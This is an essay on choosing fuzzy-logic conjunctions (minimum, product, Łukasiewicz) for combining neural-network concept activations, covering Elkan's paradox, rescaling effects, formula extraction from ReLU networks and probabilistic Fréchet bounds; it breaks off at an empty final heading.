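The Łukasiewicz conjunction adds the amounts by which its parts fall short of full truth. "Bridge" is 0.3 short and "San Francisco" is 0.4 short, so the conjunction is 0.7 short, with a truth value of 0.3. Fagin and colleagues give the parts different importance by multiplying each shortfall by a weight before adding. If "bridge" has weight 1 and "San Francisco" has weight 0.5, the total shortfall is 0.3 + 0.2 = 0.5, and the truth value rises to 0.5.

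### Whether a high value can make up for a low one

Suppose "bridge" rises from 0.7 to 0.9 while "San Francisco" stays at 0.6. The product rises from 0.42 to 0.54 and the Łukasiewicz conjunction from 0.3 to 0.5, but the minimum stays at 0.6. A high value can therefore partly make up for a low one under the product and Łukasiewicz t-norms, though the conjunction never exceeds the lower value.

The minimum gives the pair 0.1 and 1.0 the same value as the pair 0.1 and 0.2. Flinkow, Pearlmutter and Monahan (2023) consider this a drawback in *Comparing Differentiable Logics for Learning Systems*, because they want a conjunction to rise whenever one of its parts does, a property called shadow-lifting. The Łukasiewicz conjunction also lacks this property, because it stays at 0 when the two values add up to 1 or less. Flinkow et al. say that only the product t-norm has it, which is true of the t-norms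 they compare, but others have it too, such as ab/(a + b − ab).

The difference mattered little in an experiment by Flinkow and colleagues. They trained a network to recognize traffic signs and added a penalty for breaking a rule. The rule required the network to be nearly certain, for each group of similar signs, whether a sign belonged to the group. The network satisfied the rule 50% of the time without the penalty, 74% with the penalty when the minimum was used as the conjunction, and 78% when the Łukasiewicz conjunction was used. The two other t-norms fell in between. Recognition accuracy dropped from 90% without the penalty to 88% with the minimum and 85% with the Łukasiewicz conjunction. They warn that such results depend heavily on the penalty's weight.

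Elkan (1994), in *The Paradoxical Success of Fuzzy Logic*, argues that a conjunction should sometimes have a higher value than its weakest part. Suppose a watermelon is defined as a melon that is red inside and green outside, and the evidence has strength 0.5 for "red inside" and 0.8 for "green outside". Taking the minimum gives the conjunction a value of 0.5. Elkan thinks the value should be higher because the two pieces of evidence reinforce each other. In a reply published alongside the article, Dubois, Prade and Smets point out that probability theory would not give a higher value either, since two facts together are never more probable than either alone.

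They are right about the conjunction, but Elkan's intuition has a basis. A green skin makes it more likely that the melon is red inside, so the 0.5 should have gone up before anyone computed the conjunction. Similarly, a mention of San Francisco makes it more likely that an ambiguous "bridge" is a structure rather than the card game. A t-norm cannot make this adjustment because it combines the two values without revising them. One could add a rule to make the adjustment, but Elkan replies that the necessary background knowledge is often impossible to write down or would take too much work.

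### Long conjunctions and repeated parts

The three t-norms differ most on long conjunctions. For n parts, the Gödel conjunction is the smallest value, the product conjunction multiplies all the values, and the Łukasiewicz conjunction is their sum minus (n − 1), or 0 if that is negative (van Krieken, Acar and van Harmelen, 2020, *Analyzing Differentiable Fuzzy Logic Operators*). With ten parts at 0.9 each, the results are 0.9, about 0.35 and 0. The Łukasiewicz result is 0 because the ten shortfalls of 0.1 add up to 1.

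This makes it hard to compare rules of different lengths. Under the product, a rule with two parts at 0.6 each has the value 0.36, slightly higher than the 0.35 of the rule with ten parts at 0.9. Under the minimum, the longer rule has the higher value, 0.9 against 0.6. *Compact Rule-Based Classifier Learning via Gradient Descent* (Fumanal-Idocin, Fernandez-Peralta and Andreu-Perez, 2025) presents a classifier in which this problem can arise. It multiplies the degrees of a rule's conditions, and in one version the rule with the highest weighted value decides the class. A long rule is at a disadvantage there unless its learned weight compensates. Training can also drop a condition by replacing its degree with 1, which is neutral in a product.

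The same classifier sometimes selects one condition twice, which squares the condition's degree. In classical logic, "A and A" is equivalent to A, a property called idempotence. If "bridge" has degree 0.7, "bridge and bridge" has degree 0.7 under the minimum, 0.49 under the product and 0.4 under Łukasiewicz. Fumanal-Idocin and colleagues interpret the squared degree as a hedge, a modifying word such as "very".

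The minimum is the only idempotent t-norm, meaning the only one for which T(a, a) = a for every a. If T is idempotent and a ≤ b, then T(a, b) ≥ T(a, a) = a, because t-norms are monotone. T(a, b) is also at most a, because a t-norm never exceeds its smaller argument. Therefore T(a, b) = a = min(a, b).

Idempotence protects against counting the same evidence twice. An SAE can have several features for nearly the same thing, such as the two Arabic-script features that Bricken and colleagues found. If two features both respond to bridges and both have the value 0.7, a rule that requires both has the value 0.7 under the minimum but 0.49 under the product, even though the second feature adds no new condition.

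But idempotence is a disadvantage in long chains of nearly true statements. For example, each instance of the claim that a bridge shortened by one centimetre is still a bridge might be true to degree 0.999. A thousand instances lead from a clear case of a bridge to a structure ten metres shorter, which may be only a plank. The minimum of the premises is still 0.999, but their product is 0.37 and their Łukasiewicz conjunction is 0, so under the last two the premises no longer guarantee much about the plank. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes this as one way fuzzy logic dissolves the sorites paradox, the ancient puzzle about heaps that lose one grain at a time.

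Product and Łukasiewicz logic include the minimum as a "weak" conjunction alongside their own "strong" one, so a rule writer can use both. The encyclopedia describes a betting game by Robin Giles that gives both a meaning in Łukasiewicz logic. A player pays one dollar for each basic statement they assert that fails a test. Suppose "bridge" fails with probability 0.3 and "San Francisco" with probability 0.4. For a weak conjunction, the opponent picks one of the parts and the player has to assert it. A sensible opponent picks "San Francisco", which costs the player 0.4 dollars on average and gives the minimum, 1 − 0.4 = 0.6. A player who has to assert both parts expects to lose 0.7 dollars, which gives the Łukasiewicz value, 1 − 0.7 = 0.3.

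### Contradictions and two kinds of negation

In classical logic, "A and not A" is always false. If A has the value a = 0.5 and "not A" has the value 1 − a, then "A and not A" has the value 0.5 under the minimum, 0.25 under the product and 0 under the Łukasiewicz conjunction. "A or not A", which is always true in classical logic, has the values 0.5, 0.75 and 1 under the corresponding disjunctions.

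De Silva and Attikiouzel, also replying to Elkan, give an example of how odd a half-true contradiction can be. An aeroplane has crashed in a remote place, and nobody knows whether a passenger called John Doe survived. If "John Doe is alive" gets the value 0.5, so does "John Doe is dead", and taking the minimum makes it half true that he is both, which any sensible person would call impossible. Dubois, Prade and Smets consider a different kind of case, in which a man 1.75 metres tall may be tall to degree 0.5 and not tall to degree 0.5. It is not absurd to call him somewhat tall and somewhat not tall.

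The 0.5 for John Doe represents ignorance of a yes-or-no fact, while the 0.5 for the man's height represents the vagueness of "tall". A partly true contradiction is acceptable when a concept activation measures how well a vague concept fits, but it is an error when the activation represents a probability or a noisy measurement of a yes-or-no fact.

Łukasiewicz logic passes this test because its conjunction is 0 whenever the two values add up to 1 or less. This rule doesn't distinguish contradictions from compatible concepts, so "bridge" at 0.5 and "San Francisco" at 0.5 also give 0. The logic also breaks other classical laws, including distributivity. "A and (B or C)" should equal "(A and B) or (A and C)", but with all three at 0.5, the first is 0.5 and the second is 0.

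T-norm logics standardly define "not A" as "A implies a falsehood", so its value depends on the t-norm's implication. In Łukasiewicz logic, this value is 1 − a. In Gödel and product logic, it is instead 1 if a is 0, and 0 otherwise, so "not bridge" is completely false whether "bridge" has a value of 0.7 or 0.001.

This all-or-nothing negation makes every contradiction completely false, but it discards the grades, so "not not bridge" is 1 when "bridge" is 0.7. For an SAE feature, it only tests whether the feature is active at all, so slight interference can switch "not bridge" from true to false. For a probe that maps its scores to values strictly between 0 and 1, "not bridge" would never be true. Engineers therefore often combine the minimum or the product with the negation 1 − a, which van Krieken and colleagues use throughout. This is reasonable for graded activations, but a theorem about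 Gödel or product logic may not hold for the combination.

### What truth-functionality rules out

Each of these combinations breaks at least one familiar law.

| Conjunction | Negation | "A and A" equals A | "A and not A" is 0 | "Not not A" equals A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum | 1 − a | yes | no | yes |
| Minimum | all-or-nothing | yes | yes | no |
| Product | 1 − a | no | no | yes |
| Product | all-or-nothing | no | yes | no |
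| Łukasiewicz | 1 − a | no | yes | yes |

No better t-norm can fix this, as a short argument shows:

1. The value of a compound depends only on the values of its parts.
2. Sentences that are equivalent in classical logic have the same value.
3. "A and A" is equivalent to A, so the conjunction is idempotent and must be the minimum.
4. "A and not A" is equivalent to a plain falsehood, which has the value 0. The smaller of a and its negation is therefore 0, so if a is above 0, its negation is 0.
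5. "Not not A" is equivalent to A. If a is above 0, it is therefore the negation of 0, which is 1.

Every value is then either 0 or 1. Elkan quotes a more general result by Dubois and Prade, which covers all continuous connectives, and proves his own version for the minimum, the maximum and 1 − a.

Elkan's version depends on a single classical equivalence. In the running example, it makes "it is not the case that San Francisco is present without a bridge" equivalent to "either San Francisco is absent, or both are present". With "bridge" at 0.7 and "San Francisco" at 0.6, the first sentence has the value 1 − min(0.3, 0.6) = 0.7, and the second has the value max(0.4, min(0.7, 0.6)) = 0.6. A system that acts on values above 0.65 would act on the first wording of the rule but not the second. Elkan chose this equivalence because a programmer might well use it, perhaps without noticing, to simplify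 a set of rules.

The theorem states that if this equivalence holds for all sentences, then any two sentences A and B satisfy t(B) = t(A) or t(B) = 1 − t(A), where t is the degree of truth. That leaves at most two values, which must be 0 and 1 if any sentence is completely false. Klir and Yuan object that the proof uses eight equivalences, not one. Elkan answers that he meant a pattern in which any sentence, including a negated one, can replace A or B. The proof is sound on this reading. He also mentions a simpler argument. If all contradictions are equivalent, then "bridge and not bridge" must have the same value as "San Francisco and not San Francisco", but the minimum gives 0.3 for one and 0.4 for the other.

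Fuzzy logicians accept the mathematics but reject the second premise. Dubois, Prade and Smets write that no serious author in their field ever required classically equivalent sentences to have equal degrees of truth. A logic of degrees has its own equivalences, and we should expect a contradiction involving a word like "tall" to be half true. Elkan had also argued that giving up the law "A or not A" is not enough, because the values still collapse under the equivalences of intuitionistic logic, a weaker logic without that law. But this collapse depends on defining negation as 1 − a. Gödel logic, whose negation only takes the values 0 and 1, keeps every intuitionistic equivalence and still has infinitely many truth values.

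The reply works only for vague concepts, as its defenders acknowledge. In *Can We Enforce Full Compositionality in Uncertainty Calculi?*, Dubois and Prade distinguish degrees of truth, which belong to gradual statements and may be truth-functional, from degrees of uncertainty about statements that are simply true or false. Statements that are simply true or false obey classical logic, so the argument above applies to them in full. *Possibility theory, probability theory and multiple-valued logics* likewise concludes that a truth-functional account of belief reduces to plain true and false at worst and expresses very little at best.

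The two camps therefore largely agree about concept activations. If 0.7 for "Arabic script" expresses uncertainty about a yes-or-no fact, no t-norm is right in general. If 0.7 for "bridge" instead measures how well the word fits a gangway, Elkan's theorem doesn't count against fuzzy logic, but it doesn't support it either. Serchuk, in *Elkan's 'Paradox' and the Correctness of Fuzzy Logic*, rejects Elkan's paradox but holds that fuzzy logicians still need to give a positive reason for using their logic to model vagueness.

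### Red and orange

In the 1970s, the philosopher Kit Fine raised a difficulty with vague concepts. If a patch of colour is exactly on the border between red and orange, "the patch is red" and "the patch is orange" both have the value 0.5. "The patch is red and red" means the same as "the patch is red", so it should also have the value 0.5. "The patch is red and orange" should be false, because the two colours exclude each other. But in a truth-functional logic, the value of a conjunction depends only on the values of its parts, so both conjunctions must have the same value.

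If a patch is red to degree 0.5 and orange to degree 0.5, "red and red" should get 0.5 and "red and orange" should get 0. The minimum gives 0.5 to both, Łukasiewicz conjunction gives 0 to both, and the product gives 0.25 to both, so none of them is right in both cases. Distinguishing truth from uncertainty doesn't solve the problem, because nobody is uncertain about the patch.

A defender of the minimum can deny that "red and orange" is false, since people do describe such a patch as a bit of both. This is plausible for neighbouring colours, but less so for concepts with a stricter boundary between them. If a bank transfer is on the border between a gift and a loan, it is not half true that it is both. One could also use the weak conjunction for "red and red" and the strong one for "red and orange". This gives the right values, but choosing the right conjunction requires knowing what the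 words mean, so the two numbers alone no longer determine the result.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also describes an interpretation of fuzzy values as votes, in which the value of a statement is the proportion of people who accept it. Without further assumptions, these proportions behave like probabilities, so the values of two statements do not determine the value of their conjunction. But if people differ only in how sceptical they are, and each person is equally sceptical about everything, then everyone who accepts the less widely accepted statement also accepts the other. If 60% accept "San Francisco" and 70% accept "bridge", then 60% accept both, as the minimum requires. The minimum fails for the patch because the people who call it red are the ones who refuse to call it orange.

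SAE dictionaries contain pairs of features that track the same concept and pairs that stand for mutually exclusive concepts, such as "suspension bridge" and "arch bridge". Rules that use the minimum for conjunction therefore need a separate list of the exclusive pairs, with their conjunctions set to 0.

### Mapping activations to the unit interval

Everything so far has assumed values between 0 and 1, but an SAE feature can have an activation of 3 or 40. Flinkow and colleagues say that fuzzy logics need some "oracle" to map basic statements into this range. One could divide each activation by the largest one observed. One can also follow Fumanal-Idocin and colleagues, who give each numerical feature a degree between 0 and 1 for each of a few labels, such as "low", "medium" and "high".

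Flinkow and colleagues themselves give a graded value to comparisons. The statement "x is at most y" gets the value

1 − max(x − y, 0) / (|x| + |y| + 0.05).

One could apply this formula to the statement "the threshold is at most the activation". With a threshold of 14, the statement would have a truth value of 0.73 for an activation of 8, and 1 for any activation of 14 or more. Multiplying both the threshold and the activation by ten hardly changes the result, which is useful because the scale of SAE activations is arbitrary. But there are many other possible formulas, and a different one would give the same activation a different truth value.

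How much the scaling of activations matters depends on the t-norm. Suppose "bridge" has a raw activation of 7 and "San Francisco" has one of 6. Dividing both by 10, the highest activation seen so far, gives 0.7 and 0.6. If a new text then activates one of the features at 20, dividing by 20 instead gives 0.35 and 0.3. The minimum halves, from 0.6 to 0.3, as the two values do. The product drops to a quarter, from 0.42 to 0.105, and the Łukasiewicz conjunction drops from 0.3 to 0.

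The minimum is stable in this way under any increasing function f, as long as f is the same for all features. The smaller value stays the smaller one, so

min(f(a), f(b)) = f(min(a, b)).

Rescaling the values before taking their minimum gives the same result as rescaling the minimum itself. Passages ranked by the minimum therefore keep their order after rescaling, and a threshold rescaled with the values gives the same decisions. This matches a distinctive property of Gödel logic. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, whether a formula holds completely in Gödel logic depends only on the order of the values.

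Rescaling the values can reverse a ranking based on their product. Suppose one passage has the values 1 and 0.2 and another has 0.5 and 0.5. Their products are 0.2 and 0.25, so the second passage ranks higher. If the values are cosines, which run from −1 to 1, a researcher might map that whole range to the unit interval with (x + 1)/2. The values then become 1 and 0.6 for the first passage, and 0.75 and 0.75 for the second. The products are now 0.6 and about 0.56, so the first passage ranks higher.

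Negation weakens the advantage of the minimum, because rescaling can change how 1 − a compares with other activations. In the example with the new maximum, "not bridge" rises from 0.3 to 0.65 when "bridge" falls from 0.7 to 0.35. The weakest part of "San Francisco and not bridge" then changes from "not bridge" to "San Francisco". The all-or-nothing negation avoids this as long as rescaling keeps 0 at 0 and positive values positive.

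Researchers usually rescale each feature by its own maximum, which makes even a plain minimum unstable. If the highest activation of "San Francisco" in the data is 10, an activation of 6 becomes 0.6, which is below "Bridge" at 0.7. If the highest is 8, the same activation becomes 0.75 and "Bridge" is the minimum, although nothing in the network has changed. A single extreme token in the data can therefore change which concept the rule depends on.

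The product handles this case better because dividing each feature by a different constant multiplies all the products by one common factor, so passages keep their order under a given rule. For example, suppose "bridge" and "San Francisco" have the values 0.5 and 0.6 in one passage, and 0.8 and 0.4 in another. The minimum ranks the first passage higher (0.5 against 0.4), while the product ranks the second higher (0.30 against 0.32). If a new maximum halves all values of "bridge", the minimum ranks the second passage higher (0.25 against 0.4), while the product keeps its order (0.15 against 0.16). The Łukasiewicz conjunction, which also ranked the second passage higher before the change, falls to 0 for both. So the minimum suits features that share one scale of unknown shape, while the product suits features with a meaningful zero but unknown units, which better describes SAE activations.

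Scales matter less when the evidence is strong. Chandrasekaran, in another response to Elkan, recalls an experiment with Mycin, a medical expert system from the 1970s. Researchers made the uncertainty numbers in Mycin's rules much coarser, and it solved its cases just as well because it contained enough knowledge to establish or reject each diagnosis almost definitively. Values of 0.7 and 0.6 are less definitive, so the scale matters more for them.

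A better mapping would make 0.7 mean the same for every feature. Elkan suggests that the degree to which a height of 1.80 metres is "tall" could be the probability that people would call someone of that height tall. One could likewise replace each activation with the proportion of people who accept the concept in texts with that activation. This requires many human judgements for each feature. But one could also ask people whether they accept "bridge" and "San Francisco" together, and then would not need a t-norm to compute the conjunction for that pair.

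## ReLU networks as circuits of Łukasiewicz logic

Many networks are built from units that compute max(0, x), and the Łukasiewicz conjunction has the same form. The network's arithmetic may therefore determine the logic. If so, nobody has to choose one, and we can avoid the slow process of asking people about every pair of concepts.

A ReLU unit, like an SAE's encoder, takes a weighted sum of its inputs plus an offset, called the bias, and sets negative results to 0. With inputs a and b, weights 1 and 1, and a bias of −1, its output is max(0, a + b − 1), which is the Łukasiewicz conjunction. Negation, 1 − a, needs a weight of −1 and a bias of 1. The disjunction min(1, a + b) equals 1 − max(0, 1 − a − b), so it takes one ReLU unit and a subtraction. One can build a network for any Łukasiewicz formula by connecting such units.

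The product ab does not fit, because its graph is curved and a ReLU network, whose graph consists of flat pieces, can only approximate it. The negation of Gödel logic doesn't fit either, because it jumps from 1 to 0 and a ReLU network's output is continuous. The minimum does fit, because min(a, b) = a − max(0, a − b), but Łukasiewicz logic already contains it as the weak conjunction. So even if the argument succeeds, it supports a logic with two conjunctions and doesn't determine whether "bridge and San Francisco" has the value 0.3 or 0.6.

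### From a network to a formula

In 1951, the logician Robert McNaughton proved exactly which functions Łukasiewicz formulas can express. A formula with n variables assigns a truth value to every point of an n-dimensional cube with sides of length 1. McNaughton's theorem states that a function from this cube to the interval from 0 to 1 is the truth function of some formula if and only if it is continuous and consists of finitely many linear pieces, each with integer coefficients and an integer constant, such as 2a − b + 1. Logicians call these McNaughton functions. The function a/2 is not a McNaughton function because its coefficient, 1/2, is not an integer.

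Zhang and Bölcskei (2024), in *Extracting Formulae in Many-Valued Logic from Deep Neural Networks*, show that ReLU networks with integer weights and biases compute exactly the McNaughton functions, provided their outputs stay between 0 and 1 on the cube. They also give an algorithm that turns such a network into a formula. Take a network with one input x, two ReLU units and the output

max(0, 2x) − 2 max(0, 2x − 1).

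The output rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 0.5 and falls back to 0 at x = 1. The algorithm has three steps.

1. Replace each ReLU unit with units that cannot exceed 1. Let σ(t) = min(1, max(0, t)). The first unit can reach 2, so it becomes σ(2x) + σ(2x − 1). The second never exceeds 1 and becomes σ(2x − 1). The output simplifies to σ(2x) − σ(2x − 1).
2. Write a formula for each new unit. σ(2x) is "x or x", and σ(2x − 1) is "x and x". The output unit subtracts one value v from another value u, and σ(u − v) is "u and not v".
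3. Substitute the first two formulas into the third, which gives "(x or x) and not (x and x)".

At x = 0.7, "x or x" has the value 1 and "x and x" has the value 0.4, so the whole formula has the value 0.6. The network gives the same result, 1.4 − 0.8 = 0.6.

For larger sums, the second step lowers one weight by 1 at a time. If f = g + x, then

σ(f) = (σ(g) or x) and σ(g + 1).

When g lies between −1 and 0, the bracket equals x and the last part equals g + 1, so their conjunction is max(0, g + x). When g lies between 0 and 1, the last part is 1 and the bracket is min(1, g + x). Both sides are 0 when g is below −1 and 1 when g is above 1. For example, repeating this step turns σ(x − y + z − 1) into "x and z and not y".

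The formula for the tiny network is correct, but it can mislead someone who reads it classically. In classical logic, "(x or x) and not (x and x)" reduces to "x and not x", which is always false, but in Łukasiewicz logic the original formula is completely true when x is 0.5.

### Fractional weights and unbounded activations

Training rarely produces whole-number weights. For rational weights, Zhang and Bölcskei add operators that divide a truth value by a whole number. For real weights, they add operators that multiply a truth value by any number between 0 and 1. The unit σ(0.5x − 2y) becomes "half of x, and not (y or y)". These operators have no counterpart in classical logic, and a formula that uses enough of them is little more than a weighted sum in different notation.

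One can also keep plain Łukasiewicz logic and define fractions indirectly, as Preto and Finger (2026) do in *A Polynomial-Size Logical Twin for Neural Networks*. To express x/3, they introduce a new variable z and require that "z or z or z" has the same value as x and that z is at most 1/3. Without the second condition, z could be anything from 1/3 to 1 when x is 1.

The activations inside a network can also exceed 1 or be negative. In *Neural networks as fuzzy logic formulas*, Heiman, Kuusisto and Turunen (2026) allow activations to be any real number. They prove that ReLU networks with rational weights have the same expressive power as Rational Pavelka logic, which is Łukasiewicz logic with a constant for every rational number between 0 and 1. The equivalence holds only after scaling [−k, k] linearly to [0, 1], which gives an activation of 0 the truth value 0.5. This doesn't invalidate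 the proof, but it would be a strange semantics for concept activations, where 0 normally means that the concept is absent.

Heiman and colleagues also consider expressions that multiply variables together, and they have to add the product conjunction to the logic to match them. Transformer language models multiply activations together in their attention layers. So if a network's arithmetic did determine which logic fits it, Łukasiewicz logic alone would not fit a language model.

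### The missing premise

The variables of an extracted formula are the network's inputs, not human concepts. They are pixel brightnesses in an image network, or the unlabelled entries of an internal state if one starts from a middle layer of a language model. A conclusion about "bridge" and "San Francisco" therefore requires the further premise that concept activations combine in the way these inputs do. McNaughton's theorem does not support this premise, and superposition makes it doubtful, because a concept usually corresponds to a direction spread over many units.

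Suppose someone nevertheless finds a unit that adds the activations of "bridge" and "San Francisco", each divided by 10, and subtracts 1. With raw activations of 7 and 6, it outputs 0.3, which is the Łukasiewicz conjunction of 0.7 and 0.6. But if another text activates "bridge" at 20, the unit outputs 1 even when "San Francisco" is absent. Dividing the activations by 20 would keep both values from exceeding 1, but in terms of these new values, a and b, the unit computes max(0, 2a + 2b − 1), which is not a conjunction. The result also depends on the bias, and training can settle on any bias. With −0.5 instead of −1, the output for 0.7 and 0.6 would be 0.8, higher than either input.

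A perfect conjunction unit would show what the network computes, but not how true it is that both concepts are present, because that depends on what the numbers represent. *Łukasiewicz Neural Networks Extended* (2026) describes values between 0 and 1 as degrees of certainty, while Heiman and colleagues call them degrees of truth. The mathematics is the same under both interpretations, so it can't be used to choose between them. Similarly, a digital computer consists of Boolean circuits but can run a weather program that computes probabilities.

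### Length and uniqueness

An extracted formula can be too long to read. If the absolute values of a unit's integer weights add up to m, Zhang and Bölcskei's method produces a formula with up to 2ᵐ − 1 occurrences of variables, which is over a million for m = 20. Substituting formulas into one another multiplies the length further. Chaining s copies of the tiny network, so that each copy's output is the next one's input, gives a formula of length 4ˢ, or 1,024 for five copies. A network with a single hidden layer can compute the same function, but its formula's length grows roughly as 2 to the power 2ˢ⁺¹.

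In one test, Zhang and Bölcskei generated random formulas with 4 to 14 variable occurrences, built deep networks from them, and extracted formulas of almost the original length from those networks. This shows that the algorithm can recover a short formula when the network was built from one, but it isn't evidence that trained networks have short formulas.

Preto and Finger avoid this rapid growth in formula size. They rescale each unit's output to lie between 0 and 1, give it its own variable, and link the variables with additional formulas, so no formula has to be copied into another. The result is polynomial in the size of the network, but it contains a variable for every unit, so it is hardly easier to read than the weights. Preto and Finger acknowledge that people may not be able to interpret large formulas, and they see a more immediate use in formal verification, such as proving that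 small changes to an input cannot change the output.

The formula is not unique either. In a later paper, *Complete Identification of Deep ReLU Networks through Łukasiewicz Logic* (2026), Zhang and Bölcskei study networks that have different weights or layers but compute the same function. One of their examples yields the formula

(x and y) or ((y and not x) and (x and not y)).

The second half contains both "x and not x" and "y and not y", so it is always 0 and the formula reduces to "x and y". Someone who read only the longer version might think the network also checks for one concept without the other. By a theorem of C. C. Chang, any two formulas with the same truth function can be turned into each other by applying the logic's axioms finitely many times. Zhang and Bölcskei use this to prove that, apart from degenerate cases, two networks compute the same function exactly when their formulas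 can be turned into each other in this way. A network therefore determines a class of equivalent formulas, and a person has to choose which one to read.

### A perceptron as a set of weighted rules

Another approach turns the network into rules without fixing the connectives. Giordano and Theseider Dupré (2022), in *An ASP approach for reasoning on neural networks*, translate a multilayer perceptron, a network of fully connected layers, into a weighted conditional knowledge base. Each unit becomes a concept, and each connection becomes a rule about typical cases that has the same weight as the connection. In their illustration, typical penguins are birds (+100), fly (−70) and are black (+50). Opus is a bird to degree 0.8, is black to degree 0.8 and does not fly, so he scores 80 + 40 = 120 as a penguin. Reddy is fully a bird, flies and is not black, so he scores 100 − 70 = 30. A unit computes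 this weighted sum and then applies its activation function, whose output becomes the degree of the concept.

Giordano and Theseider Dupré allow only the truth values 0, 1/n, 2/n and so on up to 1, and round each unit's output to the nearest one. They do this partly because reasoning with infinitely many values is undecidable in some related logics, meaning that no algorithm can answer every question. They define two ways to combine concepts, a Gödel version that uses the minimum and a Łukasiewicz version, and both are compatible with the same network. *Many-valued Argumentation, Conditionals and a Probabilistic Semantics for Gradual Argumentation* (Alviano, Giordano and Theseider Dupré, 2022) treats units as arguments that support or attack one another and lets the user pick the connectives. It also develops a probabilistic semantics based on the same values.

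Giordano and Theseider Dupré tested the Gödel version on a small network trained to recognize robots that have a red jacket or a head and body of the same shape. They proved that the inputs with the highest output satisfy this description, and that two stricter descriptions fail. They also interpreted each of the three hidden units. For example, the inputs that activate the first one most strongly either have a red jacket or have neither a round head nor a round body.

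In a second network, the result depended on the number of truth values. With two values, the claim "typical rejected robots do not fit the description" was false because the network wrongly rejected some robots. With six, it was true because only the robots with the lowest outputs still counted as typical. Both networks had the advantage of inputs with human-readable names, such as "jacket is red", which a language model's internal state lacks.

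### A transformer with fuzzy operators built in

A designer can also choose a network's logic in advance. In *Explicit Fuzzy Logic in the Feed-Forward Layer*, Oskin (2026) devoted a quarter of each feed-forward layer in a transformer, which processes each token separately, to pairs of units that compute two values A and B between 0 and 1 and output A × B ("A and B") and A × (1 − B) ("A and not B"). The conjunction is therefore the product, which Oskin did not compare with the minimum or the Łukasiewicz conjunction.

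The model had 125 million parameters and was trained on OpenWebText, a collection of web pages. Its perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts the next token, was 19.11 after one pass through the data and 18.36 after two, compared with 19.00 and 18.32 for a standard model of the same size. It fell behind on BLiMP, a grammar test, scoring 79.0% after two passes against the standard model's 82.3%.

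Building a conjunction into a network doesn't ensure that the trained network will use it. Most of the new units did not end up combining two concepts. B carried much information only in the first layer. In deeper layers it mostly stayed near 0.5, so A × B was roughly half of A. Oskin found fewer than ten units in the whole model that clearly combined two conditions, and the average of A × B in the first layer fell from 0.195 to 0.087 during training. But in small networks trained to tell whether a string of bits contains an odd number of ones, the share of units that combined two conditions jumped from under 1% to 48% when the networks learned the task.

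Training also broke down when such units made up too much of the layer. At a share of 50%, it finished with a perplexity of 21.6, but at 75% it broke down after about 136,000 steps, and at 100% after about 16,000.

Oskin then added fuzzy quantifiers, which track whether a condition held at an earlier token. One kind keeps the larger of the current value and a faded copy of its previous value, and training sets how fast the copy fades. With the best version, the grammar score after one pass rose from 78.8% to 81.0%, level with the standard model's 80.7%. After two passes it was still 81.0%, and the standard model was ahead again. The quantifiers' values faded almost not at all before training, but after training they halved within about 1.5 tokens.

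Some of them have a clear function. One responds to words such as "more" and "rather" and raises the probability of "than" one or two tokens later, though it hardly responds to "than" itself. Oskin also reports that two-condition logic has now moved into deeper layers, but the evidence is weak because the average of A × B in layer 8 rose only from 0.008 to 0.014, and it had been 0.025 without quantifiers. This average also rises whenever A does. Only about 2% of the model's parameters belong to parts that a person could name, and each language-model result comes from a single training run.

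## Activations read as probabilities

The conjunction units in Oskin's transformer multiply two values between 0 and 1. If the values are probabilities, their product is the probability that both facts are true only when the facts are independent, meaning that learning that one is true does not change the probability of the other. "Bridge" and "San Francisco" are probably not independent, since a text about San Francisco is more likely than most to mention a bridge.

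Suppose that 0.7 is the probability that a passage mentions a bridge and 0.6 the probability that it mentions San Francisco. Each concept is then either present or absent, which leaves four possible cases. If p is the probability that both concepts are present, the four cases have these probabilities:

| | San Francisco present | San Francisco absent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bridge present | p | 0.7 − p | 0.7 |
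| Bridge absent | 0.6 − p | p − 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Total | 0.6 | 0.4 | 1 |

Every row and column has to add up to its total, so p fixes the other three cells. No probability can be negative. The lower left cell therefore requires p to be at most 0.6, and the lower right cell requires it to be at least 0.3. The same steps with any probabilities a and b give

max(0, a + b − 1) ≤ P(A and B) ≤ min(a, b).

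These limits are the Fréchet bounds. The lower bound is the Łukasiewicz conjunction, which is correct if the two concepts overlap as little as their probabilities allow. The upper bound is the Gödel conjunction, or minimum, which is correct if every passage that mentions San Francisco also mentions a bridge. The product, 0.42, lies between them and is correct if the concepts are independent. Using one of these t-norms for a whole dictionary of concepts therefore assumes the same pattern of co-occurrence for every pair.

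The distance between the bounds is the smallest of a, b, 1 − a and 1 − b, so one nearly certain concept makes the choice unimportant. If "bridge" rises to 0.98, its conjunction with "San Francisco" at 0.6 lies between 0.58 and 0.6. With many uncertain concepts, the bounds can be too wide to be useful. For example, if ten concepts are at 0.9 each, the probability that all ten are present can be anything from 0 to 0.9.

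The lower bound is a special case of a result by the philosopher Ernest Adams, which *Prefaces, Sorites and Guides to Reasoning* (Keefe, 2021) explains. In a valid argument, the improbability of the conclusion (1 minus its probability) is never greater than the sum of the premises' improbabilities. In the running example, "bridge" has an improbability of 0.3 and "San Francisco" 0.4. If the rule has a probability of 0.9, it adds 0.1. The sum is 0.8, so "Golden Gate Bridge" has a probability of at least 0.2, however the three premises depend on one another.

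### Equal probabilities, different conjunctions

An invented example shows why no formula can replace the bounds with a single number. A researcher takes 100 passages from travel writing and 100 from a news archive. The detectors give "bridge" 0.7 and "San Francisco" 0.6 in every passage. The researcher then reads the passages and counts.

| The passage mentions | Travel writing | News archive |
|---|---|---|
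| both | 50 | 35 |
| only a bridge | 20 | 35 |
| only San Francisco | 10 | 25 |
| neither | 20 | 5 |

In each collection, 70 passages mention a bridge and 60 mention San Francisco, so both detectors are perfectly calibrated on these passages. But the probability of both concepts together is 0.5 in the travel writing and 0.35 in the news archive. No function of 0.7 and 0.6 can return both values, so probability is not truth-functional. The difference can be larger for other formulas. For example, the probability that a passage mentions exactly one of the two concepts is 0.3 in the travel writing and 0.6 in the news archive.

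Negation is an exception, because the probability of "not bridge" is 1 minus that of "bridge". No passage both mentions and fails to mention a bridge, so "bridge and not bridge" has a probability of 0. The passages that satisfy "bridge and bridge" are those that mention a bridge, so its probability is 0.7. Probability theory gets both values right because it accounts for how the two parts are related. Classically equivalent sentences are true in the same cases, so they have the same probability. This does not force every value to 0 or 1, as it did in the argument against truth-functional logics, because the values of the parts no longer determine the value of the compound.

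### Vague concepts with a probabilistic structure

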